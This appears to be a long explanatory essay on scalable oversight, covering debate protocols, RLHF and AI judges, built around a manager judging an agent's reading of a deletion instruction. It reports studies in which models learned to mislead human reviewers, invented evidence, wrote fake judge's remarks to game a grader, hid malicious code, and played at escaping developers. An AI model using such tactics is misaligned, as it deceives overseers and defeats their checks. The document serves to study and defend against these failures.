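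### Putting odds on the flaw

A proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removes the need to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This continues until the question is small enough for a person to answer. The prover scores when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and it scores more for larger errors. (An error shows up as a mismatch between the estimator's figures in successive rounds or, at the end, between its figure and the person's answer.)

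Suppose the agent, as prover, divides the 4,096 accounts into four batches and claims that each is free of returning customers. One batch contains a returning customer, but neither debater knows which. The estimator can call the overall claim false and still give each batch a one in four chance of being the bad one. The agent picks a batch, probably a clean one, in which case the estimate is off by a quarter. The error falls to a sixteenth in the next round, and to one part in 4,096 after six rounds, when a single account remains. The agent has again led the debate away from the returning customer, but it has gained almost nothing.

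Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this game, a prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has what they call a stable argument can secure a certain minimum expected score by telling the truth, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right half the time can expect at most about half the score an honest one is guaranteed. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the amount rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, but the difference is manageable as long as that number is small.

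An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. One example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. So if each favourable study has at most a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most an 8 per cent chance of being overturned, even if the errors tend to occur together. By contrast, a conclusion that needs all of its 30 steps to be right could fail as much as 60 per cent of the time with the same 2 per cent doubt about each step.

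If a true claim has only unstable arguments for it, the honest prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish a true claim that rests on such an argument from a false one. They describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. For the manager, the method lowers a somewhat to keep b low. She should welcome this, since a wrong deletion harms her much more than a needless refusal.

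Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments among those likely to be stable, and an argument from a long run of consistent precedents probably is. But the reading of an instruction often depends on one clause. If section 4 protects seasonal customers, the broad reading fails for their accounts, however many other considerations favour it. A method that treats such arguments as unreliable would reject many correct readings.

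The proof concerns average scores over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong. It assumes the person's answer in the final round is correct, but the people in Liu and colleagues' study could hardly tell a culprit from an innocent suspect. It shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would produce one, and how to train language models this way is still an open question. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years, and an earlier version of the paper with this proof defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

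### Stopping when it feels clear

Most managers will follow no such protocol. They will read until they feel that they understand, and then decide. In the philosophy paper *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) argues that people often treat confusion as a sign to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough for now. Nguyen doesn't consider this foolish, because nobody has time to think everything through and we need a quick way to decide when to move on.

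People can feel that they understand something when they don't. When they really understand it, they can easily classify new cases, see how the parts connect, and produce explanations and pass them on. Anyone who can give them that same sense of ease can get them to stop inquiring before they notice what is wrong. Nguyen adds that manipulators have an advantage here, because they can shape a story to feel clear without having to make it accurate. His examples are conspiracy theories, which explain every event, and the scores and rankings that bureaucracies use, which reduce complicated values to a number. Scores and rankings can mislead people even when nobody intends them to.

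The broad reading of the manager's instruction is appealing because "Nobody has used it for a year, so we don't need it" sorts all 4,096 accounts at once, settles any case she thinks of, and takes one sentence to explain to a colleague. Under the narrow reading, she has to consult a policy with exceptions and retention periods. She will probably feel that she understands the broad reading better, and she may be right, but that isn't evidence of which reading the company meant.

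Each step of an obfuscated argument can be clear. If an argument has thirty steps and one is false, a manager who picks five at random, follows them all and feels satisfied will have missed the false one 83 per cent of the time. She could decide in advance how much to check. Nguyen grants that people can sometimes set such a threshold, but thinks many inquiries are too open-ended for it.

He presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that connects findings from several fields, and he ran no experiment. It fits the earlier finding that talking to a single AI consultant raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that the feeling that something is clear can sometimes compel belief. Even a manager who knows about the problem would then find that feeling hard to resist.

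### When the overseer falls further behind

All of this probably gets worse as the AI pulls further ahead of its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much worse. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. In one, a judge had to pick the right answer after a debate. In another, a model hid a malicious function in a computer program and a second model inspected the code. The others were the party game Mafia and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

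Engels and colleagues measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models answered better, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, using the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model. The estimated success rates were 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 for the hidden code, 9.4 for the escape and 51.7 for debate, and they generally fall as the gap grows.

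The estimate for debate is the highest of the four, but it is little better than guessing, which would make a judge right half the time. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges were right more often. The same was true of two of the three other question sets. So a better overseer gains something from debate, but the estimate suggests that one who is far behind the debaters gains almost nothing.

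These figures come from the fitted lines, and nobody observed oversight failing at those rates. The models misled their judges because the researchers told them to, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The debate estimate also assumes that the two debaters actually oppose each other. If the manager judged debates with 51.7 per cent accuracy regardless of which side was right, siding with her agent would raise her confidence in its reading from 0.70 to 0.71.

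## What training on an overseer's approval does to the test

The manager may have helped make her agent so persuasive. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. Suppose the developer of the customer-records agent trains it on the manager's decisions in this way, counting each reading she accepts as a success and each one she rejects as a failure.

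### Two ways to earn approval

She starts out accepting 80 per cent of right readings and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, so she approves 62 per cent of its readings. If the agent understood instructions better and was right 80 per cent of the time, she would approve 68 per cent. She would also approve 68 per cent if the agent understood instructions no better but persuaded her to accept 40 per cent of its wrong readings instead of 20. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn. Reading instructions better requires the agent to learn how this company works, while arguing better may only require it to learn that she dislikes paying for storage.

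The incentive to be right also shrinks as training goes on. At the start, ten more right readings in every 100 earn the agent six more approvals. If training has pushed a to 0.95 and b to 0.85, the same improvement earns only one more. The overseer then approves 92 readings in 100, which will look to the developer like a much better product. But the agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, and her approval justifies only 0.72 confidence that a reading is right.

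This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive her. Training strengthens whatever tended to come before an approval, including habits that nobody chose. The effect is like showing her the best of ten drafts, except that the selection happens before she meets the agent, so the agent could truthfully tell her that it had drafted only one argument. A company produces a weaker version of this effect when it tries out two agents and buys the one whose readings its managers accept more often.

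### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human reviewers and ordinary training methods in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, and compared each model before and after training on approval. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question to choose between two possible answers and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. All the reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the model they were judging.

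The researchers could not afford to have people rate every answer during training, so they used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

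| Task and stand-in for approval | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

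People approved more answers after training, but the answers were only slightly more often correct. In the first row, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

Because approving a wrong answer adds a mistake and approving a right one avoids a mistake, the approval and error figures also show how the extra approvals were split between wrong and right answers. If correctness had not changed, the three rows would imply about 11, 8 and 14 more approvals of wrong answers per 100 verdicts. Approvals of right answers would have fallen by about 5, risen by 1 and stayed level. Training on approval therefore raised b a good deal and barely raised a, if at all.

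The reviewers spent the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they hadn't become lazier. The material they were judging had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but people believed what the trained one invented, and it no longer started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so people relied on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of those tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The manager would face the same difficulty with a wrong reading that gives a sensible result for every account she thinks to ask about.

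When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models' answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the approval-trained model, so a tool built to catch deliberately trained deception may miss persuasiveness that developed unintentionally.

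These were small models of seven billion parameters, and the reviewers had limited time. A manager with more time might do better, but she might also have many other readings to approve.

### The gap closing in front of an AI judge

Both acceptance rates are easier to track in experiments with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its own verdicts. Before training, the judge accepted about 96 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones. After training, it accepted 96 and 91 per cent, though the model was still right only about 20 per cent of the time. If the manager starts with a confidence of 0.70, the judge's acceptance would justify raising it to 0.78 before training, but only to 0.71 after training.

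In Zhou's main experiment, the model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low, and the judge's pass rate exceeded the model's accuracy by 73.5 points. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 76 to 88 per cent of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so an interpreter that rarely misreads instructions can raise its pass rate only a little by making its errors more convincing.

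The convincing errors also fooled other judges. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, approved 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent after it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) likewise found that a jury of judges passes on a doubt its members share to the model it trains. Zhou had more success making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, which cut acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9 per cent to 1.2 per cent. This puts the judge in the position of Elrod's judge, who has already found the best reading, and protects her only on questions she can answer herself.

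This can happen even when the overseer is no weaker than the system she judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on the same kind of problem with eight judges, all but one at least as large as the model they were judging. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four points. With one of the weaker judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 per cent to 2.

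One answer that fooled a stronger judge was to a problem about three people drawing pictures. It correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The rest of the solution was fluent and correct.

Better judges were fooled less often. By the end, the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76 and 99 per cent. The gap in ability was the main variable in Engels and colleagues' estimates, but in Wang's runs the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones seemed to matter more. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two effects.

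In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small model trained with a judge whose stated confidence closely matched the truth did not learn to hack the judge. The judge's average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no more reward. The study tested only one model, and in 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left little for the model to learn from. Still, the result suggests that this kind of hacking depends on errors in the judge's approval, and that a well-calibrated judge is harder to exploit.

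### Training with somebody to object

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained models with and without an opponent to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Training a lone consultant raised the share of cases it won from 36 to 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. If her accuracy stayed at its average of 68 per cent, *a* must have risen from 0.54 to 0.68 and *b* from 0.18 to 0.32. Right and wrong answers therefore both gained 14 points, which is the loop in its simplest form. The ratio of *a* to *b* fell from 3.0 to 2.1, and the manager's confidence after an acceptance would fall from 0.88 to 0.83.

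Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and repeated the same quotations in their second speech. When a different AI judge scored the same models, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the first judge. The consultants' correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

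Most of this benefit came from seeing a case for each answer, and the opponent's replies added little. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent of the time after reading two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen what the other wrote.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on a harder task and a much more capable model. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. They used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and left it unchanged throughout. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems, slightly more than the model did at the start, but the model soon overtook it. The judge saw the whole problem and voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers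 knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

With one arguer, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The model had learned to write fake judge's remarks into its solutions, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so about 90 per cent of the time. It also declared some problems flawed and skipped steps in an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly copied the model's steps instead of checking them.

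In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and was rewarded with the share of votes the solution lost. The judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, one arguer | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a trained critic | 74.7% |
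| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between training on the judge's approval and training on the truth. This is only two points, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because only someone who has the answers can see the peaks in the table. A developer without them wouldn't know when to stop training and, with one arguer, would probably go past the peak.

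The critic had to train alongside the model, because a fixed critic did no better than none. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, since the judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, its objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the paper's title, that accuracy would then collapse. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders also lost most of their advantage over people when they had to write less. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training, and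 they acknowledge that a short limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later, even with the limit, it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore that instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy.

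Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case whether or not the client is innocent. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps only the solver, so a dishonest objection does no harm as long as the solver learns to give answers that survive it. This argument works for a developer but is less reassuring for a manager who wants to use the critic's objections to decide about one set of records.

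In a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), as Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues' model had already mastered most of the easier problems it trained on, which left it little to learn except persuasion. That could be right, but the experiments also differed in their models, judges and rules, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

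Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its evaluations to under 50 words. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Elasky and colleagues' stronger judges had gained almost nothing from replies, so replies may matter most when the overseer is too hurried to check an objection herself.

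### From mathematics to instructions

The arithmetic of approval applies to interpreting instructions as much as to mathematics, because it depends only on what earns the reward. Hacking is harder to measure in interpretation, however. Every experiment above detected it by comparing verdicts with answers that the researchers had kept out of the reward, and a developer training an agent to interpret instructions would often have no such answers to check rising approval against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of the truth on such tasks. But the convincing errors in Zhou's experiment also worked on a judge more than three times the size of the model that wrote them. That judge accepted 57 per cent of the model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 77 per cent after.

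Debate might help less with instructions, too. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible reasoning when there is no objective answer, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their own results may not extend to such tasks. In the mathematics debates, the critic's quibbles about wording rarely won a majority of votes, presumably because the problems had a settled meaning. A dispute over "records we no longer need" is about the wording itself, and a critic trained to win could always find another way to read "need".

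Learning to please a judge also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than learning to be right. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was far smaller for the model trained on the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an agent that learned from the manager's decisions about customer records could apply what it learned when interpreting an instruction about invoices.

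*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes how a judge's slight preference can become a rule in the model it trains. Suppose the manager mildly prefers readings that settle every case at once, and approves them slightly more often than they deserve. An agent trained on her approvals could learn to choose such readings every time, including for the customers who order every second Christmas.

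## Disputed meanings with no answer key

Measuring a and b, the rates at which an overseer accepts right and wrong readings, requires an answer key. Whether the manager has one depends on the kind of question the instruction raises.

### Questions somebody can settle, and questions nobody can

Sometimes the person who gave the instruction can say what she meant. If the company's operations director wrote "remove customer records we no longer need" with closed accounts in mind, one message to her settles whether the agent should also delete accounts inactive for a year. A document answers other questions. The retention policy sets how long the company keeps a closed account, and the director can't change that by misremembering it. On some questions, competent readers who have seen every relevant document still disagree.

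The customer records raise questions of all three sorts. The director knows whether she was thinking of dormant accounts, and section 4 of the policy protects seasonal customers. But suppose section 4 defines a seasonal customer as one who "orders regularly". Someone who orders every second Christmas does so at regular intervals, but not often. The company's lawyer thinks section 4 covers him, and the head of sales disagrees. Whoever drafted the section left years ago, and the director never thought about this kind of customer. If the manager asks the director now, she will get a useful decision about what to do, but it won't tell her what the instruction meant.

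A skilful argument can make a settled question look disputed, as the agent's argument did with the meaning of "need". A manager who agrees that the question is open has conceded a lot before she weighs any reasons.

A disputed statute may have a best meaning, as Chief Justice Roberts holds, but that meaning can't serve as an answer key if competent judges can't agree on it. Most debate experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise have no way to score the judge. So it is unknown whether an opponent helps the overseer on disputed questions, or whether a more skilful arguer is a better or worse guide to them.

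Even a disputed instruction has readings that no competent person would defend, such as deleting the accounts of customers who ordered last week. A researcher could still count how often overseers approve those readings, and could also check whether an overseer's verdict on the same question changes when only the advocate or the order of the arguments differs.

### How often readers differ

Developers write rules for AI systems in ordinary language, and many of those rules are open to disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The system is told that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When two passengers ask for the lobby, it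 locks them in the lift for their safety. Later it releases them, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good. The law doesn't specify which harm counts for more.

To see how common such disagreement is, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Five open models judged whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent.

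One dissenter out of five is a low bar, however, because five models that each independently misjudged a clear case 13 per cent of the time would also produce a dissent in half of the conversations. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from model errors rather than ambiguous rules. The models also mostly chose the broad reading when a narrow one led to the opposite verdict, though this varied by rule. The manager's agent may have the same tendency, in which case its preference for the broad reading is weak evidence about what the company meant.

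He and colleagues then wrote 12 strategies for interpreting rules, based on methods courts use, such as keeping closely to the text or following a rule's purpose. They had the models try these on the five most disputed rules and measured disagreement by its entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree. With yes-or-no verdicts, it is 0.72 bits for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for three to two. On every rule, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

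A company could likewise tell its agents to read every deletion instruction narrowly. The agents would then agree more often and err in the safer direction. But they might still agree on a wrong reading and all keep records that the law requires the company to delete.

### What a persuasive opinion is evidence of

Lawyers have already debated whether to trust an AI's interpretation because it is persuasive. Adam Unikowsky, a Supreme Court and appellate lawyer, gave Claude the briefs from recently decided Supreme Court cases and asked for rulings. In newsletter posts from 2024, he reported that Claude reached the same decision as the Court in all but ten cases, and that in those ten he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude could already do a justice's job.

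*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) quotes these posts at length and describes Unikowsky as willing to accept a model's output as authoritative because it reads persuasively, but that is only part of his case. The paper also reports that he wanted people to check first that the AI works, by giving it a few hundred briefs from real cases and comparing its decisions with the judges'. He suggested that veterans whose benefit claims an AI had rejected could appeal to a human judge, and he argued that a single system would be more predictable than many different judges. Claude had also read the briefs for the case, so it was closer to a judge who hears a debate than to an agent defending its own reading.

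His check is weakest on disputed questions. In the ten cases where Claude and the Court differed, he had to choose between the answer key and his own sense of what was persuasive, and he often went with his own sense. If the Court was right in those cases, an expert found the wrong answer more convincing, and the cases count towards b. If Claude was right, the Court's decisions are a less reliable key, and Claude's agreement with them elsewhere is weaker evidence.

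Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what a persuasive legal text is evidence of. A reader of a well-argued opinion usually infers that a judge worked through the law in good faith, because that best explains how the text came to exist. Similarly, a teacher infers from a good essay that the student understands the course. Both inferences, which philosophers call abduction, get weaker once software can write the text without anyone doing the work. At least two of the three authors have replaced take-home exams with supervised ones for this reason.

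Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that where an argument came from matters in court but not in mathematics. A valid proof is still valid even if its author says it came to him as a divine message. But if a judge turned out to have picked the winner by watching which labelled box her pet octopus ate from, her ruling would lose its authority however well she had written it. Juries give no reasons at all, and people accept their verdicts because of how juries reach them.

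Much of this counts against human advocates too. A lawyer's brief is not evidence that she reasoned her way to its conclusion, because her client paid her to reach it. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the model to a skilled lawyer who can justify incompatible outcomes. A judge's opinion isn't proof of honest reasoning either. Grimmelmann and colleagues list four American judges who were sanctioned for deciding matters by coin toss or, in one case, for pretending to.

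A lawyer and an AI interpreter differ mostly in their circumstances. A court knows that the lawyer is an advocate, hears her opponent and can punish her for inventing a precedent. She needs hours to write a persuasive case for a bad reading, while an AI interpreter can write one in seconds. The interpreter's overseer is also expected to give it the kind of trust that the Administrator earned by investigating. The argument therefore applies to any advocate, human or not, who presents a brief as an investigator's findings.

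It also applies less to an overseer than to a court, because the manager mainly wants to handle the records correctly. Where section 4 settles the question, she can check the agent's answer against the clause, and it doesn't matter to her how the agent came to cite it. Section 4 doesn't settle the case of the customer who orders every second Christmas, so the manager has reason to ask what people ask about juries, namely whether the right person decided and went about it fairly. She can't learn that from how well the agent writes.

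### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has made a more modest proposal. In *Snell* (2024), the parties disputed whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing such a trampoline is landscaping. Both answered yes. The court decided the case without ruling on the word, and Newsom wrote separately to suggest that judges consider whether such answers might inform their reading, much as a dictionary does.

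Newsom went further in *Deleon* (2024). The question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would mean a longer sentence. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. Their definitions varied in wording but consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Pointing a gun would not seem to meet that definition, yet the court held that the longer sentence applied, so the models' answer didn't decide this case either.

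Newsom worried that he might embrace a chatbot's definition because it matched what he already thought, and the 30 similar answers reassured him. Grimmelmann and colleagues think the answers should not have reassured him, because they show only that he could repeatedly get the answer he expected. The answers also came from three models that learned from much of the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together and provide far less evidence than 30 independent opinions.

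Grimmelmann and colleagues call this risk "projection," in which a reader lends authority to a text because it sounds right to her. If the manager already thinks of dormant accounts as clutter, that belief is part of her starting probability, p. An argument that convinces her only because it matches the belief should leave her no more confident than before, since otherwise she would be counting her own opinion twice.

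### How far a better advocate moves the verdict

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, reasoning that competent experts differ on questions that divide appeal judges. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty AI judges, each a language model with a particular reasoning setting, read the facts and one argument for each side, the two always written by different models, and decided the case.

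The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. With every judge, some advocates won significantly more than that. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won an average of 58 to 70 per cent of the time across the six pairings, and 63 to 91 per cent in the most unequal pairing.

The low end is less impressive than it looks, because the measure treats whichever advocate won more often as the stronger. With only about 100 trials per pairing, the stronger advocate would win about 54 per cent of the time on average even if the judge tossed a coin. The high end is large. If a side wins 70 per cent of the time with the better advocate and 30 per cent with the worse one, at least 40 verdicts in 100 depend on which advocate each side had.

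| Judge | Stronger advocate won, average pairing | Stronger advocate won, most unequal pairing | Verdict changed when the arguments swapped places | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Chat 3.1 | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
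| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

For the last column, the researchers first asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then showed it only GPT-5.1's case for the opposite result, a setup that resembles consultancy. The results show two reasons why a judge might seem hard to sway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its verdict, so its initial judgment was probably stable. GPT-5-nano usually did change its verdict, and when it saw two arguments, reversing their order altered the outcome 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Suttle and Lillis infer that the smallest models resisted the better advocate because they couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one.

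Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. When the conversation included its own earlier decision and the user then argued the other way, it gave in 55 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They think the problem largely disappears when the model gets arguments from two sides, because there is no longer a single user to agree with.

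Whether it is bad for the better advocate to win depends on why it won. It may have raised a point that the judge would have missed, which should improve the decision, or it may have put the same point more fluently. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against a copy of itself and gave only one of them a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, which paired two advocate models with four judges.

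The margins were mostly small, from 51 to 68 per cent, and only one was individually statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the eight results come from the same 15 cases and the same two advocates, so they aren't independent, and the true probability must be higher. Legal content seems to matter somewhat, but Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the advantage comes from content rather than rhetoric.

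People didn't provide a firmer standard. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, with both arguments in a pair defending the same side of the same case, and chose the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, and guessing would have produced agreement on about 90. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the AI judges rated GPT-4o lowest. This makes Jackson's factor of valid reasoning hard to apply to disputed questions, because trained readers may disagree about which reasoning is better as well as which reading is right.

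Suttle and Lillis think a good judge is persuadable "but not unduly so". Courts have long held that they must hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if nothing said in it could change the result. But a judge who always agrees with the most skilful advocate has handed the decision to that advocate. They give no figure for how much persuadability is too much, and call it ultimately a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue less well. The manager must strike the same balance, but the customer who orders every second Christmas has nobody arguing for him unless she arranges it.

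### When the agent has a view of its own

If a question has no answer key, the manager might still want to know which reading the agent believes and whether it argues better for that reading. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 145 questions of opinion before the team's experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. Some were moral dilemmas and others were general questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The team asked four models each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and dropped questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The models then argued for both sides before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

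All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, with or without an opponent. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief, it generally rated those against the belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt this carries over to AI systems.

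Carro and colleagues also take the persuasive advantage of sincere arguments as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's too. On average, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 78 to 86 per cent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, and they think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. But they didn't measure those beliefs, so they can't tell whether sincerity made the arguments more persuasive or the judge already agreed with them.

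The two findings imply conflicting advice for the manager. Suppose she asks the agent for its best case for each reading and grades the cases on clarity and evidence, as a conscientious follower of *Skidmore* might. If people grade as GPT-5 did, which nobody has tested here, she will tend to choose the reading the agent thinks is wrong.

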